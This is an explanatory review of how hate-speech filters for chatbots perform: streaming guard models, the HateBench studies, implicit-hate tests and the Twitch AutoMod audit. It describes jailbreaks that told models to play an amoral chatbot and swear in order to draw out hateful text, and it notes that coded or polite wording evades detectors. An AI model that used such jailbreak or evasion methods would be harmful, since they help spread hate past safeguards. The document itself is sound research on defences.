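Qwen3Guard-Stream requires two consecutive tokens for every flag. Lenin and colleagues added the 0.975 rule so their filter could also stop a one-word answer. This could matter for hate speech when a user asks whether some group deserves to be killed and the reply is "Yes".

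Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, measured how often these false alarms occur, counting any safe reply that the filter flagged at any point. The largest Qwen3Guard-Stream model wrongly flagged between 3.8% and 15.3% of safe replies on five test sets, or 9.3% on average, and caught about 70% of harmful replies within two sentences. Their own filter wrongly flagged 7.4% of safe replies and caught 90.5% of harmful ones within two sentences, but one of the five test sets came from the same source as its training data.

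### A filter that judged the prompt instead of the reply

Lenin and colleagues found a serious flaw in the first version of their filter. They had trained it on 478,532 replies, of which 144,721 were unsafe, and almost 98% of the unsafe ones were harmful from the first token. A filter could do well on such data by recognizing dangerous prompts and making little use of the replies.

To test for this, they wrote 332 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same prompt, but one turned harmful partway through and the other stayed safe. The filter passed only if it flagged the harmful reply and not the safe one.

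| Result for the pair | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Flagged only the harmful reply (correct) | 13.9% |
| Flagged both | 45.8% |
| Flagged neither | 40.4% |
| Flagged only the safe reply | 0% |

A filter that flagged replies at random, by coin toss, would classify both replies correctly in about 25% of pairs. The first version flagged both replies or neither in 86% of pairs, as one would expect if it were mostly responding to the prompt. On the harmful replies, its first alarm typically came 40 tokens before the harm began. A filter with this flaw would be useless for anyone who asks a chatbot to explain a racist slogan, because it would react to the slogan in the question whatever the chatbot answered.

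The developers corrected the flaw by training the filter on 106,043 new replies based on its own mistakes. Each safe reply was paired with a harmful one that answered the same prompt in similar words, and about half of the harmful replies began safely. The same language model had to write both replies in a pair. In an earlier attempt, different models wrote them, and the filter's score on the pairs jumped to 88% while its performance on public test sets barely changed, probably because it had learned in part to tell the two models' writing styles apart.

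Training on the new replies alone made the filter worse on the public test sets. The team therefore released an average of the old and new versions, in which each weight is halfway between the two. This raised the average F1 on six public test sets from 72.8 to 83.6 out of 100 and cut false alarms by 38%. The best Qwen3Guard-Stream model scored 81.0, and the best full-text Qwen3Guard models scored 83.6. HaloGuard 2.0 still missed 19.5% of harmful replies and wrongly flagged 14.3% of safe ones.

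The developers ran these tests themselves, and there are reasons to think 83.6 is too high. They chose the two thresholds on the same test sets, although choosing them on one half and testing on the other still gave 83.3. More importantly, they used the filter's mistakes on those test sets to design the corrective training. They kept copies and near-copies of the test items out of that training, but the new replies still targeted the kinds of mistakes the filter had made on the tests.

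They also do not report a score on the matched pairs for the released version. Averaging probably brought back some of the flaw. In an earlier round, the corrected version alone detected 72.6% of harm that began mid-reply, while the average of the two versions detected 47.6%. A provider that mainly wants to stop harmful replies early might prefer a version closer to the corrected one, even though its overall F1 would be lower.

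### What it costs to check every token

When HaloGuard 2.0 checks 64 replies at once on one H100, a powerful Nvidia chip, it takes 23.7 milliseconds to process one new token from every reply. Checking a single reply takes almost as long, at 22.2 milliseconds per token. Dividing 23.7 by 64 gives 0.37 milliseconds per token for each reply, which is a share of the chip's time and not the delay before a verdict.

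The filter can therefore keep up with a chatbot that writes about 42 tokens a second. If a chatbot wrote 80 tokens a second, the application would have to slow the reply down or show text the filter had not yet checked. Lenin and colleagues expect further optimization would make the filter considerably faster on single replies.

Other designs need less computation. *PGuard* (2026) describes a filter that can use the chatbot's own hidden state, so it does not need a second language model to read the reply. It can also report a score every few tokens instead of after each one, on the reasoning that risk usually shows in phrases or passages rather than single tokens. A company that rents its chatbot from another provider usually cannot see the hidden state, so it would need a separate filter.

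SentGuard, a filter by Yu and colleagues, instead checks a reply one sentence at a time. It examines each chunk of text while the chatbot writes the next, and the user sees only chunks that have passed. Each check takes 36 milliseconds, while a chatbot writing 160 tokens a second needs about 62 milliseconds to write an average chunk. Apart from the wait for the first chunk, only the check on the last chunk delays the reply, by 36 milliseconds.

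### How well does this fit hate speech?

None of these developers reports a separate score for hate speech. Qwen3Guard and SentGuard both put it in a category called "Unethical Acts", which also includes insults, defamation and some misinformation, so a good score in that category would not show that a filter detects hate.

A more basic limitation is that HaloGuard 2.0 could, by design, pass a reply consisting of nothing but a racial slur. It uses the rulebook from *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), Astroware's filter for prompts, which does include a policy on hate speech. The rulebook describes hate speech as dependent on context and prone to false positives, and it protects uses such as history, journalism and support for victims. But Lenin and colleagues left out a test set of insults, slurs and identity attacks because their policy treats a rude reply as safe if it gives the user no practical help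 in causing harm. A provider that wanted to block such replies would have to retrain HaloGuard 2.0 or add another filter.

The idea of a point where harm begins also works better for dangerous instructions than for hate speech. In a reply about explosives, the harm begins with the recipe, and nothing the chatbot adds later makes the recipe safe. But the next few words can completely change the meaning of a reply about prejudice. Suppose a student asks about a 19th-century cartoon and the chatbot begins, "'The Irish are vermin.' That was the message of the cartoon, and it was a lie." At the word "vermin", the reply contains only an opening quotation mark and a hateful sentence. The student's question gives the filter some helpful context, but if the filter stops the reply there, it blocks counter-speech before the chatbot has written the condemnation.

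A partly written reply should be easier to judge if it rejects a hateful claim before repeating it, as in "The cartoonist falsely claimed that the Irish were vermin." An operator could instruct the chatbot to name the source and reject the claim first. This would probably reduce false alarms, but it would also make some replies more awkward.

How developers label training data also matters. Qwen3Guard's method might handle the cartoon correctly. If most of the endings the models wrote after "vermin" condemned the phrase, fewer than 85% would count as harmful, and the token would keep its safe label. Li and colleagues' simpler method labels the nouns, verbs and adjectives in a harmful sentence as harmful, and assumes that harmful tokens occur only in harmful replies. "Vermin" then gets a harmful label in a racist reply and a safe one in a history lesson, and the filter has to learn the difference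 from the words that precede "vermin".

SentGuard's software checks a reply in chunks that average ten tokens, and it treats a comma as the end of a chunk. In "The cartoon called the Irish vermin, which was a lie", the check therefore comes just before the condemnation. Checking whole sentences would seem to solve this problem, and for hate speech, a longer chunk would be worth the extra delay.

Filters that see the complete text also make these mistakes. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) lists counter-speech and non-hateful uses of slurs among the types of text that commercial moderation services wrongly flag. Pressure to work quickly can make a filter rely too crudely on slurs, as *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (Shukla, Chong and colleagues, 2025) found with the live-chat filter on the video platform Twitch. Filters that check replies as they are being written often block sensitive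 but harmless ones, according to *FreoStream* (2026).

Implicit hate may be caught too late. A polite argument that some minority should lose the vote may become hateful over several sentences, and careful readers would disagree about where. A streaming filter can take all the earlier sentences into account, but it may not reach its threshold until the user has read most of the argument.

Developers could measure both problems with a version of the matched-pair test. The two replies in each pair would answer the same question and quote the same slur, but one would endorse the slur and the other would condemn it. Neither Alibaba nor Astroware reports such a test.

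### What to do after a stop

The filter only raises an alarm, and the application decides what happens next.

| Action | What the user sees | Main drawback for hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the reply off | An unfinished reply | It may end on a quoted slur, just before the condemnation |
| Replace the rest | An unfinished reply, then a refusal or a safer ending | The hateful part may stay on the screen |
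| Go back and rewrite | A pause, then a different reply | The application must hold some text back |
| Ask a slower filter | A pause, then the original reply or a block | It takes more time and computing power |
| Finish, then send for review | The whole reply | The user reads any hate speech before a reviewer does |

Cutting the reply off is the simplest option, but a poor one for hate speech. If a false alarm stops a reply that quotes "The Irish are vermin" in order to rebut it, the user may see the quote without the rebuttal, which is worse than the complete reply. If the alarm is correct, the user has still seen the hateful text that appeared before the stop, which, as Yu and colleagues note, the application cannot withdraw. Lenin and colleagues recommend holding back a short stretch of text when any leak would be unacceptable.

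Holding text back also lets the chatbot rewrite it before the user sees it. Zhao, Yuan and their team, the developers of Qwen3Guard, combined their filter with CARE, a system that keeps the latest 40 tokens hidden, deletes them after an alarm and has the chatbot try again up to five times. With a small Qwen chatbot and prompts designed to draw harmful replies, the share of safe replies rose from 47.5% to 85.7%, and another model's ratings of the replies' quality also rose. The average extra wait was 70 tokens, or just under two seconds at 40 tokens a second. These results again cover all harms, not just hate speech. A false alarm for hate speech could lead the chatbot to rewrite an accurate history lesson without the quotation the student had asked about.

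A second check is better suited to quoted slurs. *PGuard* can send flagged text to a slower filter that reasons about it, without delaying the rest. For hate speech, the application could pause the display at the first alarm, let the chatbot finish the paragraph out of sight, and give the slower filter both the prompt and the full paragraph, including any condemnation of the slur. Only users whose replies raised an alarm would have to wait for this check, though a hidden buffer of 40 tokens would delay the start of other replies by about a second.

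## How accurate are detectors on hate speech written by machines?

The best evidence on machine-written hate speech comes from HateBench, a 2025 test of detectors that read complete texts, and from a 2026 study that repeated it. The two best detectors on HateBench classified 85% to 87% of the texts correctly. Detectors do much worse on hate speech phrased as a reasonable argument, and where hate speech is rare, most of the texts they flag may not be hate speech.

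### The HateBench study

Shen and colleagues gave six language models short prompts such as "Say something toxic about" or "Say something good about", followed by the name of one of 34 identity groups. They ran each prompt three times on its own and three times inside each of two jailbreaks. After they removed the refusals, 7,838 texts remained, most of them a few sentences long. Human readers labeled 3,641 of these hateful and 4,197 not hateful. The jailbreaks produced 91% of the hateful texts.

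The team then tested eight detectors. The table shows their macro-averaged F1 on all the machine-written texts, on those from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on comments people posted on Reddit, Twitter and YouTube.

| Detector | All machine-written texts | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Human comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TweetHate | 0.864 | 0.840 | 0.824 | 0.742 |
| OpenAI endpoint (older model) | 0.852 | 0.905 | 0.658 | 0.632 |
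| LFTW, from Meta | 0.825 | 0.844 | 0.710 | 0.660 |
| Perspective | 0.821 | 0.878 | 0.621 | 0.679 |
| HSBERT | 0.785 | 0.813 | 0.606 | 0.548 |
| Detoxify (Original) | 0.782 | 0.782 | 0.598 | 0.595 |
| BERT-HateXplain | 0.755 | 0.773 | 0.613 | 0.558 |
| Detoxify (Unbiased) | 0.730 | 0.700 | 0.584 | 0.543 |

TweetHate, an open classifier trained on 13 collections of tweets, had the best overall score. It raised fewer false alarms than the OpenAI endpoint (precision of 0.892, against 0.807) but missed more hate speech (recall of 0.808, against 0.896).

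Every detector did worse on the human comments than on the machine-written texts, even though developers mostly train detectors on human writing. The machine-written texts were probably easier because a model told to write something toxic about a named group tends to attack it openly. People's comments are more varied, and many make sense only as part of a conversation.

Some detectors may also score high on public test sets because they were trained on them. The OpenAI endpoint scored 0.999 on HateCheck, a well-known set of test sentences, and Shen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trained on it. HateBench was new when they ran their tests, so the detectors could not have been trained on it.

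### Why scores fell on GPT-4

Seven of the eight detectors did much worse on GPT-4's texts than on GPT-3.5's. Shen and colleagues conclude that detectors work less well on text from newer models. They attribute this to GPT-4's texts being harder to read and using a wider vocabulary, and to its swearing, which appeared in 53% of its harmless texts, compared with 17% of GPT-3.5's. One GPT-4 text used very crude language to praise women's talent for multitasking, and the OpenAI endpoint flagged it as hate.

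Perspective scored lower on GPT-4's texts than on GPT-3.5's because it flagged more of the harmless ones as hateful. It passed 81.5% of GPT-3.5's harmless texts but only 46.3% of GPT-4's. Together with the F1 scores, these figures imply that it caught slightly more of the hateful texts from GPT-4, about 98% compared with 94% for GPT-3.5.

Both jailbreaks told the model to play an amoral chatbot and swear repeatedly in every sentence. GPT-4 wrote far fewer hateful texts than GPT-3.5 (321 against 1,079), so it seems to have often sworn as instructed without attacking the group. The drop in scores is good evidence that many detectors mistake swearing for hate, but weak evidence that they fail on newer models in normal use, because few ordinary users give such instructions. TweetHate's score barely changed, perhaps because people on Twitter often swear without attacking anyone.

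### The 2026 re-run

In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with the same prompts and jailbreaks. They used the original six models and three newer ones, and got 1,836 texts from each, or 16,524 in total.

| Model | Hateful texts, 2025 study | Hateful texts, 2026 re-run | Refusals, 2026 re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1,079 | 455 | 1,043 |
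| GPT-4 | 321 | 0 | 1,137 |
| Vicuna | 703 | 874 | 201 |
| Baichuan2 | 677 | 873 | 111 |
| Dolly2 | 551 | 857 | 8 |
| OPT | 310 | 742 | 24 |
| GPT-5-nano | not tested | 0 | 1,521 |
| gpt-oss-20b | not tested | 0 | 1,520 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | not tested | 1,253 | 6 |

Three OpenAI models wrote no hate speech, which shows that two widely known jailbreaks no longer worked on them, though other prompts still might. In OpenAI's own harder test, about 10% of gpt-oss-20b's answers to prompts about non-violent hate were unsafe. Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, refused only six times and wrote hateful texts in 68% of its attempts. Anyone can download it, so people can still generate hateful text when OpenAI's models refuse.

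Becker and colleagues write that detectors still perform worse on text from newer models such as GPT-4 and GPT-5. But the new collection from their re-run contains no hateful text from GPT-4, GPT-5-nano or gpt-oss-20b, so it can't be used to measure how much hate speech from those models a detector would miss.

### An OpenAI model as judge

Becker and colleagues did not have the resources to label 16,524 texts by hand, so they used GPT-5-mini to label them according to the United Nations definition. To check the labels, they labeled 900 of the new texts themselves. Its labels matched theirs on 88% of these texts. It found 92% of the hateful texts, but about a fifth of the texts it labeled hateful were not.

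Its instructions may have contributed to these false alarms, because two of their four examples of hate were crude insults that named no identity group.

The results for OPT show how much the labeling could affect the counts. Both teams used the same downloadable version, yet the count of hateful texts rose from 310 to 742 and refusals fell from 703 to 24. Small differences in how the teams ran the model might explain part of this. The judge's labeling probably explains more, since it disagreed with the human labels on 36% of the OPT texts in the sample. Mistral's total may also be too high, but if a fifth of its 1,253 texts were mislabeled, about 1,000 would still be hateful.

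GPT-5-mini's labels could also inflate the scores of detectors that make the same mistakes. On the original HateBench texts, which people labeled, TweetHate had an F1 of 0.844 and omni-moderation, the newer model behind OpenAI's endpoint, had 0.838. On the new texts, which GPT-5-mini labeled, omni-moderation led with 0.891, while Perspective scored 0.835 and TweetHate 0.824. Becker and colleagues suspect that omni-moderation did so well because OpenAI made both it and GPT-5-mini. The human-labeled results are therefore a safer guide, and they show no clear winner.

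GPT-5-mini had an F1 of 0.865 on those human-labeled texts, slightly better than any of the specialized detectors in the re-run. So a general model with a one-page prompt can match them, though it costs more to run than a small classifier.

Some scores in the two studies are closer than they look. Shen and colleagues averaged the F1 for hateful texts with the F1 for acceptable ones, while the re-run appears to report only the F1 for hateful texts. Perspective's 2025 score on GPT-3.5's texts was 0.878, but it comes to about 0.93 when recalculated for hateful texts alone, in line with the re-run's 0.933. For GPT-4's texts, both studies come to 0.61. This difference in scoring probably also explains some of the re-run's very low scores on human comments, such as 0.484 for Perspective and 0.520 for omni-moderation.

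A more serious limitation of both studies is the age and size of the models that wrote the texts. Most are open models with about 7 billion weights, released between 2022 and 2024, and GPT-5-nano is the smallest of its family. Neither study includes a leading model from 2026, a long conversation or a reply based on other people's posts, and neither tests a guard model such as Qwen3Guard or gpt-oss-safeguard. The scores measure how well older classifiers recognize short, mostly blunt statements about a named group.

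### Thresholds and the word "gay"

The original paper did not give the detectors' thresholds, so Becker and colleagues worked them out from the published data. For their own tests, they chose the threshold that gave each detector its highest F1 score on the texts. This makes the detectors look somewhat more accurate than they would be in use, because a provider has to choose a threshold before seeing the messages.

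The threshold needs to be chosen more carefully for some detectors than for others. The F1 scores of TweetHate, LFTW and both versions of Detoxify hardly changed over a wide range of thresholds. Those of Perspective and omni-moderation fell quickly on either side of the best threshold, and those of HSBERT and BERT-HateXplain were erratic. *Model-Dependent Moderation*, by Fasching and Lelkes, compared seven systems and found that switching detectors can change the outcome too.

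At the re-run's thresholds, every detector except BERT-HateXplain wrongly flagged many harmless sentences about gay people. Perspective flagged 87 hateful texts correctly and 508 harmless ones wrongly. In one of the harmless texts, the speaker called gay people "awesome" and was glad to be gay. It is unclear which texts these counts cover, because they total 595, while HateBench contains only 222 texts about gay people and the new collection only 314.

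The problem disappeared when the researchers returned to the original study's results, so they blame their own thresholds. But the detectors were already sensitive to the word "gay". When Shen and colleagues hid one word at a time in 1,000 texts, "gay" affected the scores most for Perspective, the older OpenAI model and TweetHate. If the threshold is slightly too low, a detector that is sensitive to a group's name can therefore produce hundreds of false alarms, even if its overall F1 looks good.

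All these results are for texts that nobody had altered to avoid detection. Both teams also found that people can often get hateful text past the detectors by disguising it, and that omni-moderation is only slightly harder to evade this way than its predecessor.

### What the scores mean when hate is rare

Nearly half of the HateBench texts are hateful (46%), which is far more than in ordinary chatbot traffic. Omni-moderation's precision on them was 0.823 and its recall was 0.854. From these two numbers, one can work out how often it flagged acceptable texts:

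1. It caught 0.854 × 3,641, or about 3,109 hateful texts.
2. Those were 82.3% of everything it flagged, so it flagged about 3,778 texts in total.
3. The other 669 flags were false alarms. Divided by the 4,197 acceptable texts, that is a false positive rate of about 16%.

Suppose the same detector checks 10,000 messages, of which 1% are hateful. It catches about 85 of the 100 hateful messages. If it also flags 16% of the 9,900 acceptable ones, it raises nearly 1,600 false alarms, and only about 5% of its flags are correct, compared with 82% on HateBench.

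The table shows the same calculation for lower false positive rates, keeping recall at 0.854. The last column uses the share of hate that Markov and colleagues found in OpenAI's traffic in 2022.

| False positive rate | Correct flags if 1% of messages are hateful | Correct flags if 0.17% are hateful |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 5% | 0.9% |
| 1% | 46% | 13% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 59% |

Ordinary traffic should produce a much lower false positive rate than HateBench does. Every acceptable text in HateBench is about an identity group, and about half of these texts came from models instructed to swear. Most real messages are about topics such as code, homework or recipes, and contain nothing resembling hate speech. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a paper on detecting scams and impersonation, makes the same point about tests built from deliberately difficult harmless cases. It recommends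 estimating the false positive rate from a service's own traffic and reporting precision for a range of plausible base rates.

Measurements on real traffic support this, although they cover all kinds of harm. Versions of the *PGuard* filter blocked, on average, 3.7% to 5.1% of harmless text prompts and 2.3% to 2.8% of harmless responses. A filter for hate alone should block fewer harmless messages, because it can make mistakes in only one category.

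But a low rate is not guaranteed. In *Bielik Guard*, Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) tested seven guard models on 3,000 randomly chosen prompts that people had sent to Polish chatbots, and judged each model by its own definition of unsafe text.

| Guard model | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Bielik Guard (0.1 billion weights) | 0.63% | 77.7% |
| HerBERT-PL-Guard | 4.70% | 31.6% |
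| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion weights) | 9.30% | 13.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 (1 billion weights) | 16.50% | 7.8% |
| Qwen3Guard (0.6 billion weights) | 17.17% | 11.4% |

Two of these models raised false alarms on real prompts as often as omni-moderation did on HateBench. They were small multilingual models working in Polish, so larger ones would probably do better in English. The researchers also built the best-scoring model. They labeled only the prompts that at least one guard had flagged, so the test doesn't measure how much harmful text each guard missed.

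A good score on a test set would not have revealed the problem. *Baszta* (2026), a study of another Polish classifier, notes that a guard flagging a lot of text can have a high F1 on a test set that is 44% harmful but very low precision on real traffic.

Hate was also Bielik Guard's weakest category. On a separate test set, its two versions had F1 scores of 0.63 and 0.67 for hate, compared with about 0.88 or higher for self-harm and sexual content. Wróbel and colleagues attribute this to how much judgments of hate depend on context and the person judging.

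The best test of hate detection at a realistic base rate comes from social media. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, by Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), trained native speakers labeled 540,000 tweets chosen to represent a full day on Twitter in September 2022. Only 0.29% were hateful. No detector achieved both high precision and high recall at any threshold. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 caught most of the hateful tweets only at very low precision. Most false alarms were tweets that were offensive but didn't attack an identity group.

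Detection results look much better when hate is common in the test data. In *The Surge of Anti-Semitism in German Social Media* (2026), the open model Gemma 4 31B had an F1 of 0.83 for antisemitic posts, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had 0.79 while running about five times faster. Judging from the scores, roughly a third of the posts in that test were antisemitic. Patel and colleagues found an F1 of only 0.66 for the best of eight older models, but just 17% of the tweets in their test were antisemitic. The improvement may therefore come partly from the easier mix as well as from the newer models.

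Detectors are more useful for ranking texts than for classifying each one. Tonneau and colleagues found about half of the hateful tweets among the 3.2% with the highest scores. At a base rate of 0.29%, fewer than one in 20 of those top-scoring tweets would be hateful, which is far too few to justify blocking them all. But a reviewer could find about half of the hateful tweets by reading only that 3.2%. A chatbot provider could likewise use the scores to choose which conversations people review afterward.

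### Hate speech phrased as an argument

The scores above come mainly from fairly open hate. Implicit hate is harder to detect, and language models can write it in large amounts. An early collection, ToxiGen, contains about 274,000 machine-written toxic and harmless statements about 13 minority groups, according to *When to Invoke* (2026). *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier research in which standard classifiers did worse on ToxiGen's implicit hate than on explicit hate, and GPT-4o often misread hateful metaphors.

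Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz (2026), in *SoftHateBench*, measured how much worse detectors perform when the same hostile opinion is worded more politely. They took 4,745 hateful posts from existing collections and identified the opinion behind each one, such as "this group should be expelled." Software then wrote an argument for that opinion but left out the conclusion. The argument starts from a belief that most people share, such as "groups that increase crime harm the community," and adds a claim that the target group increases crime in the town. Readers must infer for themselves that the group should be expelled.

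The researchers used the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.1 to make two subtler versions of each argument. The first replaces the group's name with a coded reference. The second turns the argument into a social media post that uses disclaimers and hints and never names the group. The table shows the percentage of texts each system recognized as hateful.

| System | Original posts | Polite argument | Coded group name | Disclaimers and hints |
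|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 91.6 | 70.4 | 49.4 | 49.8 |
| Gemma3-4B | 97.4 | 73.5 | 56.8 | 42.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 78.7 | 48.9 | 28.6 | 10.7 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 82.2 | 61.1 | 37.0 | 10.7 |
| Qwen3Guard-4B | 57.9 | 27.7 | 70.8 | 42.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 (1 billion weights) | 71.2 | 16.5 | 5.2 | 0.6 |
| HateRoBERTa | 68.9 | 12.3 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Average of all 12 systems | 76.8 | 43.5 | 32.9 | 21.2 |

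Older classifiers such as HateRoBERTa missed nearly all of the subtlest posts, which contain few of the words these classifiers rely on. Guard models were inconsistent. Llama Guard 3 did almost as badly as the older classifiers, while Qwen3Guard caught more hate when the targeted group's name was coded than when it was stated plainly. gpt-oss-20b did worse than the much smaller Gemma3-4B on all four kinds of text, even though it wrote out its reasoning.

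These results are complicated by the fact that people did not find all the rewritten texts hateful either. Three annotators checked 500 examples of each kind, and by majority vote they found a hostile opinion that could be inferred in 85% of the polite arguments, 76% of those with coded names and 64% of the posts with disclaimers. A detector that always agreed with the annotators would score about 64% on the posts with disclaimers, the subtlest kind. The detectors' average of 21.2% is still about a third of that.

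Second, the main test contains no acceptable texts. A system that called everything hateful would score 100%, so Gemma3-4B's high scores could come partly from flagging too much. Su and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure false alarms.

They also gave three of the models the missing steps of the argument. Giving Qwen3-4B the unstated premise, such as that the group harms the community, raised its detection rate on the subtlest posts from 23.0% to 92.4%. The researchers conclude that the models can recognize hostility but fail to work out the implied steps. This is plausible, but the premise is itself an openly negative claim about the group, so the model may just have reacted to the added sentence. A fairer test would have the model write the premise itself, and would also include harmless arguments to see whether it invented hostile premises for those too.

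Detection was weakest for hostility based on politics or social class, which often takes the form of a policy proposal. A post arguing for fewer work visas because local wages are falling can closely resemble one that uses wages as an excuse to drive a minority out. A filter strict enough to stop the second post might also stop a chatbot from explaining the argument in the first. Without harmless arguments like the first in the test data, nobody can tell how far a provider could safely lower its threshold to catch implicit hate.

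## Do filters treat groups, contexts and languages alike?

Filters score the same hostile sentence differently depending on which group it names, and most work worse outside English. They also block many harmless messages from the people hate speech usually targets, often because of a single word.

### The same sentence in seven systems

Fasching and Lelkes compared seven systems on 1.3 million sentences they built from interchangeable parts. Each hateful sentence began with "all" or "some", followed by one of 125 groups and one of about 55 hostile phrases, such as "are a plague on society". Nearly all the sentences then added a clause that hinted at hostility, urged violence or called for a specific act. Combining the parts in every possible way gave 958,500 hateful sentences, or 7,668 for each group, and the remaining sentences were positive or neutral. Matching sentences differ only in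 the group's name, so any difference in a system's scores for them must come from the name.

Two of the seven systems were moderation endpoints, from OpenAI and the French company Mistral, and a third was Perspective. The other four were general language models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3), which the researchers asked to rate each text for hate speech from 1 to 10, without defining the term. The average score for a hateful sentence, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's endpoint. The table shows the averages for two of the groups.

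| System | "Christians" | "Woke people" |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral endpoint | 0.970 | 0.943 |
| OpenAI endpoint | 0.814 | 0.417 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.711 | 0.646 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.642 | 0.538 |
| GPT-4o | 0.588 | 0.464 |
| Perspective | 0.588 | 0.508 |

Some of the disagreement between systems comes from their scales. The endpoints' scores express confidence, while the language models were prompted to rate severity, with 10 meaning "extreme hate speech". GPT-4o's score of 0.464 for "woke people" seems to correspond to about 5 out of 10, labeled "moderate hate speech" in the prompt.

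Comparisons within one system are safer than comparisons between systems. OpenAI's moderation endpoint scored the same phrases almost twice as high when they were about Christians as when they were about "woke people". This fits OpenAI's definition of hate, which covers religion but not political views.

The yes-or-no decisions also varied. Both endpoints seemed to use fixed thresholds, about 0.40 for OpenAI and 0.63 for Mistral. The language models' thresholds varied by group. Mistral Large began to flag sentences at a score of around 0.4 for Christians and 0.5 for Asians. Claude and GPT-4o flagged nearly every sentence containing certain slurs, however low the score.

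The wording of the prompt explains little of this. Fasching and Lelkes tested ten prompts on 1,000 sentences, and each model gave almost the same answers with every prompt.

### Which groups got uneven protection?

Across the seven systems, hateful sentences about sexual orientation had the highest average score (0.82), followed by those about race (0.79) and gender (0.77). The averages were lower for social class (0.58), education (0.56) and interest groups, such as animal rights activists (0.50). Scores also varied more in these last three categories. The researchers conclude that the systems recognize hate against traditionally protected groups more readily.

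That conclusion is probably right, but two features of the study exaggerate the gap. OpenAI's definition of hate leaves out class and education, so its endpoint's low hate scores for those categories may just reflect that definition. Some groups' lists also contain more slurs than others. Judging from the paper's appendix, five of the eight terms for sexual orientation and six of the nine for gender are slurs, while most of the education terms are neutral, such as "graduate students". A slur raises the score regardless of the rest of the sentence. Neutral names give a fairer comparison, and the systems disagreed on those too. The average score for "Asians" ranged from 0.627 with Perspective to 0.999 with Mistral's endpoint.

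The study did not compare the systems' scores with people's judgments, so it cannot show which system was right. The researchers have since begun that comparison, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*.

### Praise that contains a slur

Most systems gave positive sentences without slurs an average score below 0.02, but Mistral's endpoint and Perspective averaged about 0.1. Mistral's endpoint gave scores above 0.99 to praise of white nationalists and Ku Klux Klan members, while OpenAI's gave such praise 0.03 or less. Fasching and Lelkes count the high scores as false positives, but a platform could reasonably want to block praise for the Klan. Mistral's endpoint also gave praise of blind people an average score above 0.1, which is a clearer mistake.

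The systems disagreed most when a positive sentence contained a slur, as in "All [slur] are great people." For slurs against Black people, Claude's average scores ranged from 0.855 to 0.998, while OpenAI's endpoint's ranged from 0.018 to 0.142. Neither approach is right in every case, because the speaker may belong to the group and have reclaimed the word. A company that switched from one of these systems to the other would abruptly change how it treated reclaimed slurs, even if its written policy stayed the same.

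Companies have since retired or replaced some of the tested systems. Anthropic retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet on October 28, 2025, according to its *Model deprecations*. Mistral's *Moderation & Guardrailing* describes a new moderation model and lists March 31, 2026 as the old one's deprecation date. OpenAI will shut off developers' access to GPT-4o on January 14, 2027, two weeks after Jigsaw closes Perspective. OpenAI's moderation endpoint is still running, although the company may have updated the model behind it. The exact scores are therefore mostly of historical interest, but anyone could test the replacements on the same sentences.

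### The Twitch audit

AutoMod screens the live chat beside video streams on Twitch. To test it, Shukla and colleagues set up streams that only they could see and had automated accounts post more than 107,000 comments from four research collections. They turned on AutoMod's filters for disability, misogyny, sexuality and gender, and race and religion, all at the strictest level. Other automated accounts recorded which messages AutoMod held back.

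| Collection | Hateful messages blocked | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| SBIC (real comments) | 19% | 9% |
| DynaHate (written to fool detectors) | 41% | 41% |
| ToxiGen (machine-written implicit hate) | 7% | 2% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus (real comments) | 6% | 3% |
| Overall | 22% | 16% |

AutoMod missed 78% of the hateful messages, and about 90% of those it missed contained no profanity. To test whether it relied on slurs, the researchers took 110 hateful messages it had allowed and replaced each group's ordinary name with a slur. AutoMod then blocked all 110.

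Twitch's AutoMod also wrongly blocked harmless uses of sensitive words. In a test using educational or empowering sentences that GPT-4o wrote around 20 such words, it blocked 89.5% at a medium setting and 98.5% at the strictest, although Twitch's guidelines allow sensitive words "in an empowering way" when the intent is clear. These sentences were chosen to be difficult, so the 16% in the table is a better guide for harmless messages in general, though even those messages came from collections about hate speech.

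AutoMod also ignored the surrounding conversation. It blocked 35 of 100 hateful messages sent on their own, and the same 35 when the researchers mixed in 100 harmless ones.

Chatbot filters that rely on particular words will make the same two mistakes. But the 22% figure is weak evidence of how a modern guard model would perform. Large language models did better than AutoMod when the researchers gave them Twitch's guidelines, and a guard model can process the prompt and the reply together.

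A streamer can allow a particular word on their own channel, but a chatbot user usually cannot adjust the provider's filter. A viewer whose chat message is blocked loses one comment, while a blocked prompt may stop someone from getting help with abuse they have received.

### Why identity words cause false alarms

Hateful texts name their targets, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" appear unusually often in the hateful part of a training set. A classifier can reduce its training errors by treating the words themselves as evidence of hate.

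The logistic function shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that 1,000 texts in a training set contain the word "gay" and people have labeled 600 of them hateful, while only 5% of the other texts are hateful. A classifier that used only this word would learn a *z* of ln(0.05 ÷ 0.95), or −2.94, for texts without it and ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or 0.41, for texts with it. The word would add 3.35 to *z* and raise the score from 0.05 to 0.60. "My gay brother is visiting on Sunday" would then score below a threshold of 0.5 only if other evidence lowered *z* by more than 0.41. A real classifier also uses the other words, which weakens the effect but does not necessarily remove it.

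Developers can correct the imbalance by adding harmless texts that contain the word. In this example, they would have to add 11,000 to bring the share of hateful texts down to 5%, and they would have to repeat the process for every group.

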